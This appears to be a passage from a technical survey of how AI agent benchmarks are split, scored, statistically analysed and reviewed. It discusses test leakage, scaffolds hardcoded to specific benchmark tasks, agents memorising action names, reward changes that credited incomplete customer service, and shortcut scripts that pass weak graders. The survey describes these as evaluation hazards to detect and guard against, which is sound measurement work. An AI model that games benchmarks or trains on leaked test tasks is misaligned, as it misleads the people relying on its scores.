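| Domains | repairing a customer's phone connection | the agent's skills carry over to other kinds of service |

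*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) proposes that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the test set should differ from the training set. Of the 17 agent benchmarks it reviews, only 5 had or planned a suitable held-out set, while 7 had no held-out set and no sign of plans for one.

One of its examples is WebArena, which has 812 tasks, most of them on copies of six websites. The leading agent of the time, STeP, scored 35.8%, over 10 points more than the next best. STeP's developers had written procedures for specific WebArena tasks, such as opening a Reddit user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the web address. Such procedures are a sensible way to automate a known job, but this one would break if the site changed its addresses and would be useless on another site. WebArena did not test agents on unseen websites, so readers could not tell how much of a score came from this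 kind of preparation and how much from general skill at using the web.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that every agent benchmark needs a split by environment as well as by task. This is too strict for some purposes. A shop that wants an agent only for its own customers needs to know how the agent handles new requests under the shop's existing rules.

A benchmark can also report separate results for test tasks that differ from the training tasks to varying degrees. *Trace2World* (2026) describes 50 simulated apps, 40 of which supply training tasks. In its test set, 256 tasks put new details into familiar workflows, 512 have new workflows in familiar apps, and 176 take place in the ten remaining apps. The designers held out one app from each domain, so these 176 tasks test agents in new apps but not in new domains.

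Holding out whole domains often leaves few test tasks. For one of its test sets, *ToolCompass* (2026) holds out tools from five subject areas, including zoology and sports. Only 32 of the 200 test queries need such a tool, so each of those 32 queries changes the score on held-out tools by about three percentage points.

AppWorld's challenge set has 417 tasks, each requiring at least one function from Amazon or Gmail, two apps that no training task uses. GPT-4o solved about 49% of the normal test tasks and 30% of the challenge tasks. Unfamiliar apps probably don't explain this difference, because GPT-4o presumably hadn't trained on AppWorld's training tasks, so the apps in those tasks would have been as new to it as Amazon and Gmail. The challenge tasks also require more coordination between apps, which makes them harder. A better measure of generalization would be how much training on AppWorld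 raises an agent's score on each set.

### Splits in practice

Liu and colleagues initially published AgentBench's 269 development tasks with their answers and checking scripts, but withheld its 1,091 test tasks.

Researchers outside the AgentBench team now appear to have access to its withheld test tasks. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an operating-system score of 9.03%, which equals 13 of the 144 withheld tasks and is impossible with the 26 public ones. *Harness-R1* (2026) uses a standard test set of 300 tasks for AgentBench's database environment, exactly the size of the withheld set. A current AgentBench score therefore does not guarantee that the agent's developers had never seen the tasks.

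τ-bench has separate training tasks for retail, but only one public set of 50 for the airline. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) uses those 50 tasks for both training and testing, with new conversations, and labels the result as performance on seen tasks. τ²-bench has an official split, with 40 retail, 20 airline and 40 telecom tasks for testing. Each domain's database, tools and policy are the same on both sides, so this is a split by task only.

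Some teams split a benchmark's tasks themselves. For example, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) divides the τ²-bench retail tasks into 80 for training, 10 for development and 24 for testing. The paper describes the 24 test tasks as previously used, so readers know they are not a fresh test set.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu et al., 2026) divided the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 by difficulty into 36 for development and 53 for testing. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code and the paper's own system, Arbor, then each had 48 hours to improve the official scaffold.

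| Scaffold | Development tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Official version | 58.3% | 69.8% |
| Improved by Codex | 63.9% | 73.6% |
| Improved by Claude Code | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| Improved by Arbor | 72.2% | 77.4% |

Claude Code's changes raised the development score by the equivalent of six tasks, but the test score by only one. Arbor's changes raised the development score by five tasks and the test score by four. Without the split, Claude Code's scaffold would have looked like the best of the four scaffolds.

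Arbor's test score is probably somewhat too high, because Arbor used the 53 test tasks during its search. In each of up to 20 rounds, it adopted its best new version only if that version beat the current one on the test tasks. The test tasks therefore served partly as a second development set. A third set, unused until the end, would have given a less biased score.

*DarwinX* (2026) separates development and test tasks more strictly. The team used an automated search to improve a scaffold on 94 TerminalWorld tasks, then froze the scaffold and ran it once on 41 others. With Claude Opus 4.8, it solved 28 of the 41 (68.3%).

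### What developers can tune

Developers can use training tasks to change a model's weights, or they can leave the weights fixed and improve the agent's prompt, saved memory or other parts of its scaffold. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that overfitting the agent's code is a much more serious problem than having test tasks in a model's training data, because developers can write knowledge of the tasks directly into the code. In principle, an agent that looked up stored answers could score 100% on many benchmarks.

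An agent that takes notes after each trial will keep learning during the test unless it is prevented from doing so. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) froze each agent's memory, skills or scaffold at several points and ran it on the same held-out tasks with note-taking switched off. It concluded that the agents could repair failures but struggled to generalize from them.

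Software can also enforce a split. In *EMMA* (2026), a study of agents with memory, the program that loads the tasks checks a digital fingerprint of the split and won't run if the fingerprint doesn't match.

The Nemotron-Terminal models are an example of tuning the weights. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* trained them on hundreds of thousands of trajectories that a stronger model had produced on other tasks. It first removed every prompt that shared 14 consecutive words with a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. The largest model's score on that benchmark rose from 3.4% to 27.4%.

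However, the team also used Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores to compare ways of filtering the data and organizing the training, so the benchmark served for both development and testing. Choosing options that scored well by chance might have added a few points to the final score, but it couldn't plausibly explain a 24-point rise.

### Practising on a simulated customer

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to customer service, with GPT-4o simulating the customer. It first taught models to use tools from about 2,000 example trajectories, then trained them by reinforcement learning on all 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in τ-bench.

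The model attempts each task eight times, with a reward r of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success gets a value of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the program strengthens what the model did in the successful attempts and weakens what it did in the others. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the rewards don't indicate which behaviour to prefer.

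Zhao and colleagues removed τ-bench's requirement that agents tell the customer certain facts, because they found that this requirement kept models from learning to use the tools correctly. The change made training easier but also rewarded incomplete service. In the water bottle task, for example, an agent could earn full reward without telling Mei Davis how much the exchange would have saved her.

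The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 67.3% on τ²-bench's retail tasks, 45.4% on airline and 28.3% on telecom. Its training had covered retail and airline, although τ²-bench changed some of the tools and rules in those domains. Only telecom tests whether the training carries over to a new domain.

An agent trained this way may also adapt to the habits of its simulated customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o is wordier and politer than people are when it plays the customer. An agent that practises only with GPT-4o therefore gets little reward for learning to draw information out of a terse customer. New tasks won't reveal this weakness if the same model plays the customer in the test. Evaluators would need to hold out the simulator as well as the tasks, by testing the agent with a different simulator or with people.

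### Learning the interface instead of the task

Developers often train agents to imitate the trajectories of a stronger model. An agent can learn from these trajectories what each action does, or only which action names usually follow one another. Either way, it can earn the same score on new tasks as long as the action names stay the same.

Gu and colleagues separated the two by renaming the actions, using synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in another. The tasks, the effects of the actions and their written descriptions stayed the same, so an agent that relies on the descriptions should do about as well as before. The table shows some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

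| Environment | Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | AgentLM-14b, trained on trajectories | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Web shopping | GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| Web shopping | GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| Operating system | AgentLM-14b, trained on trajectories | 14.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Operating system | GPT-4o-mini | 21.5 | 22.2 | 6.9 |
| Household | Qwen3-8B before training | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
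| Household | Qwen3-8B after training | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

AgentLM-14b beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points at web shopping with the original action names, but almost always failed once the names changed. Some trained agents kept calling actions by their old names. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini also lost most of their score in some tests that replaced the names with symbols, even though they hadn't trained on these trajectories. Meaningless names can evidently make a task harder for reasons other than memorization.

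The Qwen3-8B results are the clearest evidence because they compare one model before and after training. Training raised its household score by 5 points with the original names, but lowered it by 10.5 points when synonyms replaced those names and by 14.5 when symbols did. In many of the other tests, though, trained models lost much of their gain after the renaming but still did better than before training.

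### How test tasks leak

*Contamination* means that test tasks or their solutions have reached the model or its scaffold before the test. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a τ-bench airline scaffold from the benchmark's official code because its file of worked examples contained actual test tasks. They had already spent about $1,000 running it when a tool that uses language models to search trajectories exposed the problem.

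The success rates alone would not have exposed the leak. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page says the results were removed on 8 December 2025. The lack of an airline training set may have contributed to the mistake, since there were no separate tasks to take examples from.

Keeping the test set private prevents developers from copying its tasks into a prompt or training on them. But outsiders can't check private tasks for faults, and developers can still overfit by submitting many versions and keeping the one with the best score. The tasks may also not stay private, as AgentBench's test set suggests. Kapoor and colleagues, who used the public test sets of GAIA and AssistantBench, caution that the private sets behind the official leaderboards may contain a different mix of tasks.

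Trajectories can leak tasks too, so the Holistic Agent Leaderboard encrypts the ones it publishes. This makes automated programs that collect training text less likely to pick them up.

A canary string, like the one in Terminal-Bench's task files, works only if developers search their training data for it and the leaked copy still includes it. Someone who describes a task and its solution in a blog post will probably leave the string out. Searching the training data for 14-word sequences that also appear in the benchmark, as the Nemotron-Terminal team did, can find copies without the string but misses paraphrases.

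New tasks avoid the problem until they leak too. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a method for generating new tasks in τ²-bench's three domains. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of up to 15 tool calls, and language models turn these into customer requests, make the tasks harder and check that they can be solved. A full replacement set cost $725, or about $2.50 per task for writing and checking.

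The new tasks still use the old databases, tools and policies, so an agent that has memorized a shop's rules keeps that advantage. A lower score on the new tasks doesn't prove contamination, because they also differ in difficulty from the originals. To estimate the effect of contamination, evaluators would need to compare the drop in score with that of an agent known not to have seen the originals.

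## What a success rate measures statistically

A published success rate comes from a limited number of tasks, often with only one or a few trials of each. Another run of the same tasks, or another set of similar tasks, would give a somewhat different number. The rate is also an average, so it doesn't show whether an agent succeeds every time on some tasks or some of the time on all of them.

### Three ways to count successes

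If c of a task's n trials succeed, the task adds c/n to the average that makes up the success rate. Two other metrics ask what would happen over k trials. pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Yao and colleagues estimate them by averaging these fractions over all tasks:

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and it is 0 when k is larger than n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four trials of a task, and k is 2. The four trials form six pairs, three of which contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5. With only one failure, every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

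Counting the pairs gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. Squaring the success rate, which gives 0.75² = 0.56 here, overestimates on average, because a lucky extra success raises the square by more than an unlucky failure lowers it. The two methods differ most when k is close to n. For an agent with 19 successes in 20 trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is 0, while raising the success rate to the 20th power gives 0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

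pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep one that works, as with code that has good tests. A customer-service agent usually gets one chance with each customer, so pass^k is a better guide to whether a company can rely on it.

### What the average hides

Two imaginary agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with.

| Agent | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
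|---|---|---|---|
| always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| solves every task 60% of the time | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

The first agent's failures are predictable, so a company could send those requests to a person. The second agent could fail on any request.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on more than 60% of trials in τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks quite reliably.

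Newer models are also inconsistent. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, a 32-billion-parameter model described in *LOGIGEN* (2026) fell from 81.6% on single trials to 56.1% at k = 4. Guy and colleagues ran models 20 times on each of the 507 business tasks in their Microsoft benchmark. Claude Opus 5 fell from 66.5% to 47.5% at k = 20, and Kimi K3 from 57.4% to 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@20 of 89.4% but a pass^20 of only 10.9%, so it could solve most of the tasks at least once but few of them dependably. (Kimi K3's 17.60% would be 89.2 of the 507 tasks. It therefore can't be a simple count of tasks with 20 successes, and it may come from the method that gives higher estimates.)

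### Variation between tasks and between trials

A success rate varies by chance for two reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, so the score depends on which tasks the designers included. The same agent can also succeed on a task in one trial and fail in the next. If σ_b² is the variance between tasks, σ_w² the average variance between trials of the same task, N the number of tasks and n the number of trials of each, then

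variance of the success rate = (σ_b² + σ_w²/n) / N.

The *standard error* is the square root of this variance. It measures how far the success rate typically lies from the rate the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. With one trial per task and a success rate of s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N). About 95% of the time, the success rate should lie within 1.96 standard errors of that long-run rate. The table shows both figures for a success rate of 50%.

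| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5.3 points | ±10.4 points |
| τ-bench, retail | 115 | 4.7 points | ±9.1 points |
| AgentBench, operating system | 144 | 4.2 points | ±8.2 points |

These figures are calculated as if the tasks were a random sample from a larger pool, as Miller (2024) proposes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Designers choose their tasks rather than sampling them at random, so the margins are only a guide to how an agent would do on similar tasks. Someone interested only in the 115 retail tasks can ignore variation between tasks, but not variation between trials. A single run of GPT-4o on those tasks gave 65.2%, compared with an average of 61.2% over several runs.

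An agent can also get the same score in two runs while succeeding at different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs on 278 tasks, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time.

The share of variation that comes from differences between tasks, rather than between repeated trials, depends on the agent and the benchmark. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran Anthropic's Sonnet five times on 87 tasks and found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between trials, so 78% of the variation came from the tasks. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found shares from 30% to 77%, depending on the model and difficulty level. Voice agents vary more from trial to trial. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), differences between scenarios accounted for only 27% to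 31% of the variation in task completion.

The share of variation that is between tasks can also show whether agents with similar scores differ in consistency. In Guy and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of trials and GPT-5.4 on 65.4%. The published standard errors imply that this share was about 82% for Opus 5 and about 57% for GPT-5.4. Opus 5 was therefore closer to always solving some tasks and never solving others.

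### Why more trials don't replace more tasks

Repeating trials reduces only the σ_w² part of the variance, while adding tasks reduces both parts. Miller gives an example in which the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. The table applies these values to different ways of running an evaluation.

| Tasks | Trials of each | Total trials | Standard error |
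|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 4.5 points |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 4.1 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |

With the same 500 trials, using ten times as many tasks halves the standard error. Mustahsan and colleagues show that spreading a fixed number of trials over as many tasks as possible always gives the most precise average. This holds even for voice agents, because each new task also brings a new trial. But good tasks are expensive to write, so developers may run out of them long before they run out of money for trials. Estimating pass^k also requires repeated trials of each task, however many tasks there are.

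A common mistake is to treat 10 trials of 50 tasks as 500 independent results. In the example above, this would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of the correct 4.5. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in their first formula for confidence intervals, but their later formula separates the two kinds of variation.

Evaluators can also reduce variation between trials by lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its output is. AgentBench set it to zero. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model would answer one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. This turns the randomness within each question into larger differences between questions, which repeating the trials cannot remove.

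### Related tasks

The formulas above also assume that tasks are independent. The 168 tasks in AppWorld's normal test set, for example, come in groups of three variants. If an agent always passed or failed all three variants together, the test would contain only 56 independent results, and the standard error at a score of 50% would be 6.7 points instead of 3.9. The true standard error lies between these values, depending on how closely results on the variants agree.

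Miller gives a formula for *clustered standard errors*, which account for correlation within each group of tasks. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. The same caution applies to the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, since many share the same faults. The correction does not make a single shop representative of all shops.

### Comparing two agents

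When two agents attempt the same tasks, it is wasteful to compare only their overall scores. Both usually find the same tasks hard, and comparing them task by task removes this shared variation. Suppose agents A and B each attempt Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks once, with these invented results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 36 | 14 |
| **A fails** | 4 | 35 |

A solves 50 tasks and B solves 40, a difference of 11.2 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of this difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 7.4 points. The 95% margin of error would be ±14.6 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

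In a paired comparison, each task gets a difference of 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error is calculated from the spread of these differences. Here it is 4.6 points, which gives a margin of ±9.1 points, so the lead is statistically significant. Only the 18 tasks where one agent succeeded and the other failed affect the result. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses the same 18 tasks to check whether a split of 14 to 4 is more uneven than chance would normally produce.

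Small benchmarks can miss real differences even with pairing. Miller calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points requires 969 tasks, ignoring variation between trials. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions imply 1/12, which gives about 730 tasks. With the corrected variance and Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, 89 tasks could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more with one trial per task, or 11.5 points or more with five. Even with unlimited trials, the smallest reliably detectable difference would be 8.6 points.

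Leaderboards compare many agents at once, which makes false positives more likely. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would find about two "significant" differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore combines pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons in its analysis of six models on 1,497 shared questions.

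### When a benchmark stops separating the best agents

A benchmark is *saturated* when it no longer distinguishes the leading agents. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (November 2026) argued that much of the problem lies in the scoring, although the usual explanation is that the tasks have become too easy. They re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks, using paired tests to sort agents into tiers. An agent starts a new tier only if it is significantly worse than the leader of the tier above.

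The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified score too close together to be ranked reliably, as do the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-bench Verified, neighbouring agents are at most 1.4 points apart, which is less than the benchmark's grading errors and well below the gap of about 6.3 points required to detect a difference reliably. Each of the ten solves only 76% to 80% of the tasks, so they still have tasks left to solve.

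More tasks or trials would help with this problem, but they would not show how far a run exceeded the pass mark, because a pass/fail grade doesn't record it. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which solutions earn points, and its official score separates the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues replaced the points with a pass for matching the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but the new grade did not record by how much.

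Each pass mark distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability. When the pass mark was raised to the contest winner's score, the ten best later models split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero.

Some Terminal-Bench tasks measure performance but report only whether it meets a limit. One asks the agent to speed up a slow database query, and its test reports whether the running time is within the limit but not the time itself. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 work like this. They reran 13 of them with four models, three times each, and recorded the measurements. Three of the models passed every run of a portfolio-optimization task, but Claude Opus 5's programs were typically 10.9 times as fast as the baseline, while the other two models' programs were 1.3 times as fast.

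### A graded score

To use these measurements, Dong and colleagues propose

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base))).

G is 1 if the result passes the basic checks and 0 otherwise. J is the measured quantity, such as running time. J_base is its baseline value, and J_ref is its value for a strong reference solution. Suppose the original query takes 8 seconds and the reference solution takes 2 seconds. The table shows the scores of four correct programs.

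| Running time | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | log(1) / log(1/4) | 0 |
| 4 seconds | log(1/2) / log(1/4) | 0.5 |
| 2 seconds | log(1/4) / log(1/4) | 1 |
| 1 second | log(1/8) / log(1/4) | 1.5 |

The score is logarithmic, so each halving of the running time earns the same credit, whether the program starts at 8 seconds or at 2. Without the logarithm, a few tasks with huge improvements could dominate the average. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of a linear score but only 11% of the logarithmic one. The upper limit of 3 prevents a single task from counting too much. The score excludes cost, so an agent can't make up for poor results by being cheap.

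On ALE-Bench, this graded score restored the three tiers. Partial credit capped at the reference did not, because the leading models were already above it. But on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the graded score separated the top models into only three tiers, while pass/fail grades separated them into four. Most of the evidence that a higher pass mark fails comes from ALE-Bench, and the release dates of some models tested on it are estimates.

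Dong and colleagues also tested higher pass marks only on the same tasks, but a real new version usually has new tasks. Terminal-Bench 3.0 separated models that had scored close together on version 2.1. But its scores are not comparable with the older ones, whereas a graded score with fixed baselines could stay comparable across versions.

Many tasks have no quantity to grade, and Dong and colleagues found no such quantity in a sample of 20 τ²-bench tasks. For example, a refund either reaches the right account or doesn't, and an agent that completes three of four steps may leave the customer no better off. Partial credit for steps could help developers see where an agent fails, but averaging it into the success rate would change what the rate measures.

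### Combining scores from different environments

Benchmarks with several environments or domains often have one overall score, which depends on how much each part counts. For GPT-4o on τ-bench, Yao and colleagues averaged the retail and airline scores equally and got 48.2%. Counting every task equally would have given 53.3%, because the retail domain is easier and has more than twice as many tasks.

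AgentBench's eight environments differ even more, and they use different metrics. Liu and colleagues found that a plain average would depend too heavily on environments with high scores, such as web shopping. They therefore divide each score by the average of all 27 models in that environment:

overall score = (1/8) · Σ s_j / m_j,

where s_j is the model's score in environment j and m_j is the average. A model that was exactly average everywhere would get 1, and GPT-4 got 4.01. The average was 30.7 in web shopping but only 3.5 in a set of lateral-thinking puzzles, so a point gained on the puzzles counts almost nine times as much as a point in web shopping.

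These weights depend on which models the team happened to test. Nineteen of the 27 were openly available, and many of those scored close to zero in several environments. The last column below shows the scores recalculated with averages from only the eight commercial models.

| Model | Plain average | Official score (27 models) | Score with weights from 8 commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.1 | 4.01 | 1.83 |
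| Claude 2 | 33.3 | 2.49 | 1.07 |
| Claude | 32.3 | 2.44 | 1.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.9 | 2.32 | 1.14 |

GPT-4 stays first, but the order of the other three reverses even though their results haven't changed. Liu and colleagues fixed the weights so that later models would not alter earlier scores. This keeps scores comparable over time, but each environment's weight still reflects the weaknesses of models from 2023.

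An overall score can't show how an agent's strengths vary across tasks, however the tasks are weighted. In Guy and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, but it succeeded in only 50.0% of trials on hotel and travel bookings, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5.4. The booking score is more relevant to a travel company than the overall score.

### Testing with fewer tasks

Developers who test an agent after every change may not be able to afford to run the full benchmark each time. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways of choosing a subset of tasks on ten benchmarks, using published results from 12 to 101 agents per benchmark. They measured error as the difference between an agent's success rate on the subset and on the full benchmark. The table gives the median error for three of the methods when each chose 20% of the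 tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks chosen | Random choice | Spread over categories | Hardest tasks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 of 500 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points | 25.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 18 of 89 | 7.7 points | 4.1 points | 18.0 points |
| τ-bench, airline | 10 of 50 | 10.8 points | 13.0 points | 14.0 points |

The second method groups tasks by features such as type, source and length, then takes one from each group in turn. It had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on a set of programming contests its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. Random choice was never the best method, but its median error stayed below 11 points on all ten benchmarks. With GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running only a selection of tasks spread over the categories cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a success rate within 0.8 points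 of the rate on the full benchmark.

The third method uses a language model to estimate each task's difficulty. It gives poor estimates of the success rate because its sample is unrepresentative by design, but it is good at finding failures. On SWE-bench Verified, it found a median of 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with about 27 for random selection. A developer looking for faults to fix may prefer it, even though the tasks it selects cost more to run.

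These errors are measured against the score on the full benchmark, which is itself uncertain. A subset of 18 Terminal-Bench tasks can't estimate an agent's ability on similar work better than the 89 tasks it comes from, and a different result on one task moves the subset score by 5.6 points. Small subsets are therefore better for detecting a serious drop after a change to an agent than for ranking agents with similar scores.

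*EarlyEval* (2026) instead saves money within each task. It stops a trial once further steps seem unlikely to change the outcome, and predicts the grade from the trajectory so far. This avoids the error from leaving out tasks but adds error from the predictions.

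## Reviewing, repairing and retiring benchmarks

Running more trials makes a score more precise but doesn't correct a faulty task. Designers have to look for faults before release, then repair or remove any faulty tasks they find later.

### From proposal to accepted task

Contributors to Terminal-Bench 3.0 first propose an idea for a task, then submit the finished task as a pull request. The table lists the checks that Terminal-Bench applies during this process. The organisers state the purpose of the trial runs and the expert review, but the faults in the other rows are inferred from what each check examines.

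| Check | Who or what does it | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal review | a language model and a human reviewer | an idea that is too easy, unrealistic or impossible to grade |
| Static checks | programs that inspect the files without running the task | missing files, wrong formats |
| Agent judge | an AI agent that examines the submitted task | contradictions between the instruction, solution and tests |
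| Trial runs | the oracle, leading and cheating agents | a task that is unsolvable, unclear or open to shortcuts |
| Expert review | a reviewer and a senior reviewer | an unrealistic task, or tests that don't match the instruction |

Reviewing proposals first saves contributors from building tasks that would be rejected. Bercovich, who has reviewed tasks for the benchmark since August 2025, reports that the organisers rejected the first several proposals for version 3.0, but that many good tasks followed the first good one. The review rules exclude any task an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days, such as writing a simple compiler.

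To tell a hard task from an unfair one, Bercovich recommends running a leading model on the task five times and reading the logs to see what the failures have in common.

Selecting tasks that models do badly on also affects what the scores mean. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, accepted only 26 of roughly 400 tasks that had passed its automated checks. Its reviewers rejected a task if a leading agent's average over three attempts got two-thirds of the way from the starting design's score to the highest possible score. If those scores were 10 and 100, for example, an average of 70 would rule the task out. Low scores on the finished benchmark therefore partly reflect how the designers chose the tasks. The filter can also disadvantage the models used for screening, because it removes tasks they do well on but keeps tasks that only other models do well on.

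### Writing a good task

Bercovich argues that most people write benchmark tasks the way they write prompts, repeating and emphasizing what matters to help the agent succeed. Because a task is meant to test whether the agent can succeed, it should state the goal once and leave the method to the agent.

One of Bercovich's own tasks gives the agent a short instruction to install Windows XP in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the container. The installer normally requires someone to click through its windows, so the agent has to build a new installation disc containing the answers to every question. The tests check for 12 Windows files on the virtual disk and compare a screenshot with the real login screen. The task was too slow for Terminal-Bench 1.0 because the installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes.

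*Over-prescriptive instructions* tell the agent which steps to take. In the invented file-permission task, they would say to list the files, leave out mia's and change the rest, which gives away most of the solution. Bercovich also wants instructions to be brief, because every extra detail can introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests don't check. Most of the benchmark's reviewers hold this view less strongly, as Bercovich acknowledges. Even the Windows task specifies a network port and a web server for remote viewing, because Bercovich needed to see whether the installation was working.

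Tests can be over-prescriptive too. Bercovich describes a task about Linux permissions with two sets of tests. One checked whether the right people could perform the right operations, and the other read the permission settings directly. An agent could achieve the goal with slightly different settings and still fail the second set.

A task has *clerical difficulty* if agents fail because of its output format. An agent might calculate an invoice total correctly but fail because it wrote a dollar sign where the grader accepts only a plain number. Correct formatting matters at work, but a score that depends mostly on such errors isn't a good measure of engineering skill.

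*Solutions that assume hidden knowledge* are harder to notice. Suppose the agent has to match invoices that contain misspelled names. The author invented the misspellings, so their solution can use a matching rule that catches all of them. An agent with an equally sensible rule might miss one and fail. The oracle run doesn't reveal this fault, because the author's solution passes. Someone has to read the solution and check that it investigates the problem as an agent would have to, instead of going straight to the answer.

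### Where other guides disagree

Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, agrees with much of this and recommends realistic tasks that domain experts write or specify and that challenge leading models. The paper also recommends control submissions, which test a grader with work of known quality. *OWE-Bench* does this by checking that an invalid submission gets the lowest score and that the unchanged starting design gets its expected score.

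Terminal-Bench's rules and Steunebrink differ on subjective grading. Terminal-Bench allows a model judge only in rare cases, and only if the author can show that it essentially never makes a mistake, for example because several different models always give the same verdict. Steunebrink develops a detailed system for designing rubrics and would test judges against people in a pilot study. The choice of tasks explains much of this difference. One of Steunebrink's examples is management consulting, where no test suite can check whether the advice is good. Terminal-Bench can leave such tasks out, but it then measures a narrower range of work.

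*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a Hugging Face guide by Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026), suggests starting from existing public tasks and putting the effort into expert knowledge and validation. Bercovich wants contributors to turn problems from their own work into new tasks. Reusing a task takes less work than writing a new one, but agents may already have seen its solution.

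PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of Hugging Face's guide to building agent evaluations, describes the guide's main example, which reuses the Raman task from Terminal-Bench. A physics laboratory wants an agent to fit curves to the peaks in graphene measurements and calculate a ratio that indicates defects. Before testing any models, the team wrote a script that skipped the fitting and read off the height of each peak. The script got the right ratio on all eight test spectra, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The team therefore added checks on the fitted values of each peak.

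The team then ran each model three times per spectrum. One model, gpt-oss-120b, failed 13 times. Only two of these failures were bad fits, and the other 11 runs produced no results file. Both kinds count as failures in the score, and the team told them apart by reading the trajectories. Steunebrink would include this kind of diagnosis in a benchmark's regular output.

A laboratory like this also has less reason to want hard tasks. A public leaderboard needs tasks that still distinguish between the best agents, but a laboratory would welcome a score near 100% if it plans to hand its peak fitting over to an agent.

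### Why repairs break comparisons

Repairing or removing a task can change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 74 tasks, or 54.1%. If the organisers remove two tasks that every agent solves, its score falls to 38 of 72, or 52.8%. If they then remove two tasks that the agent refused to attempt, its score rises to 38 of 70, or 54.3%.

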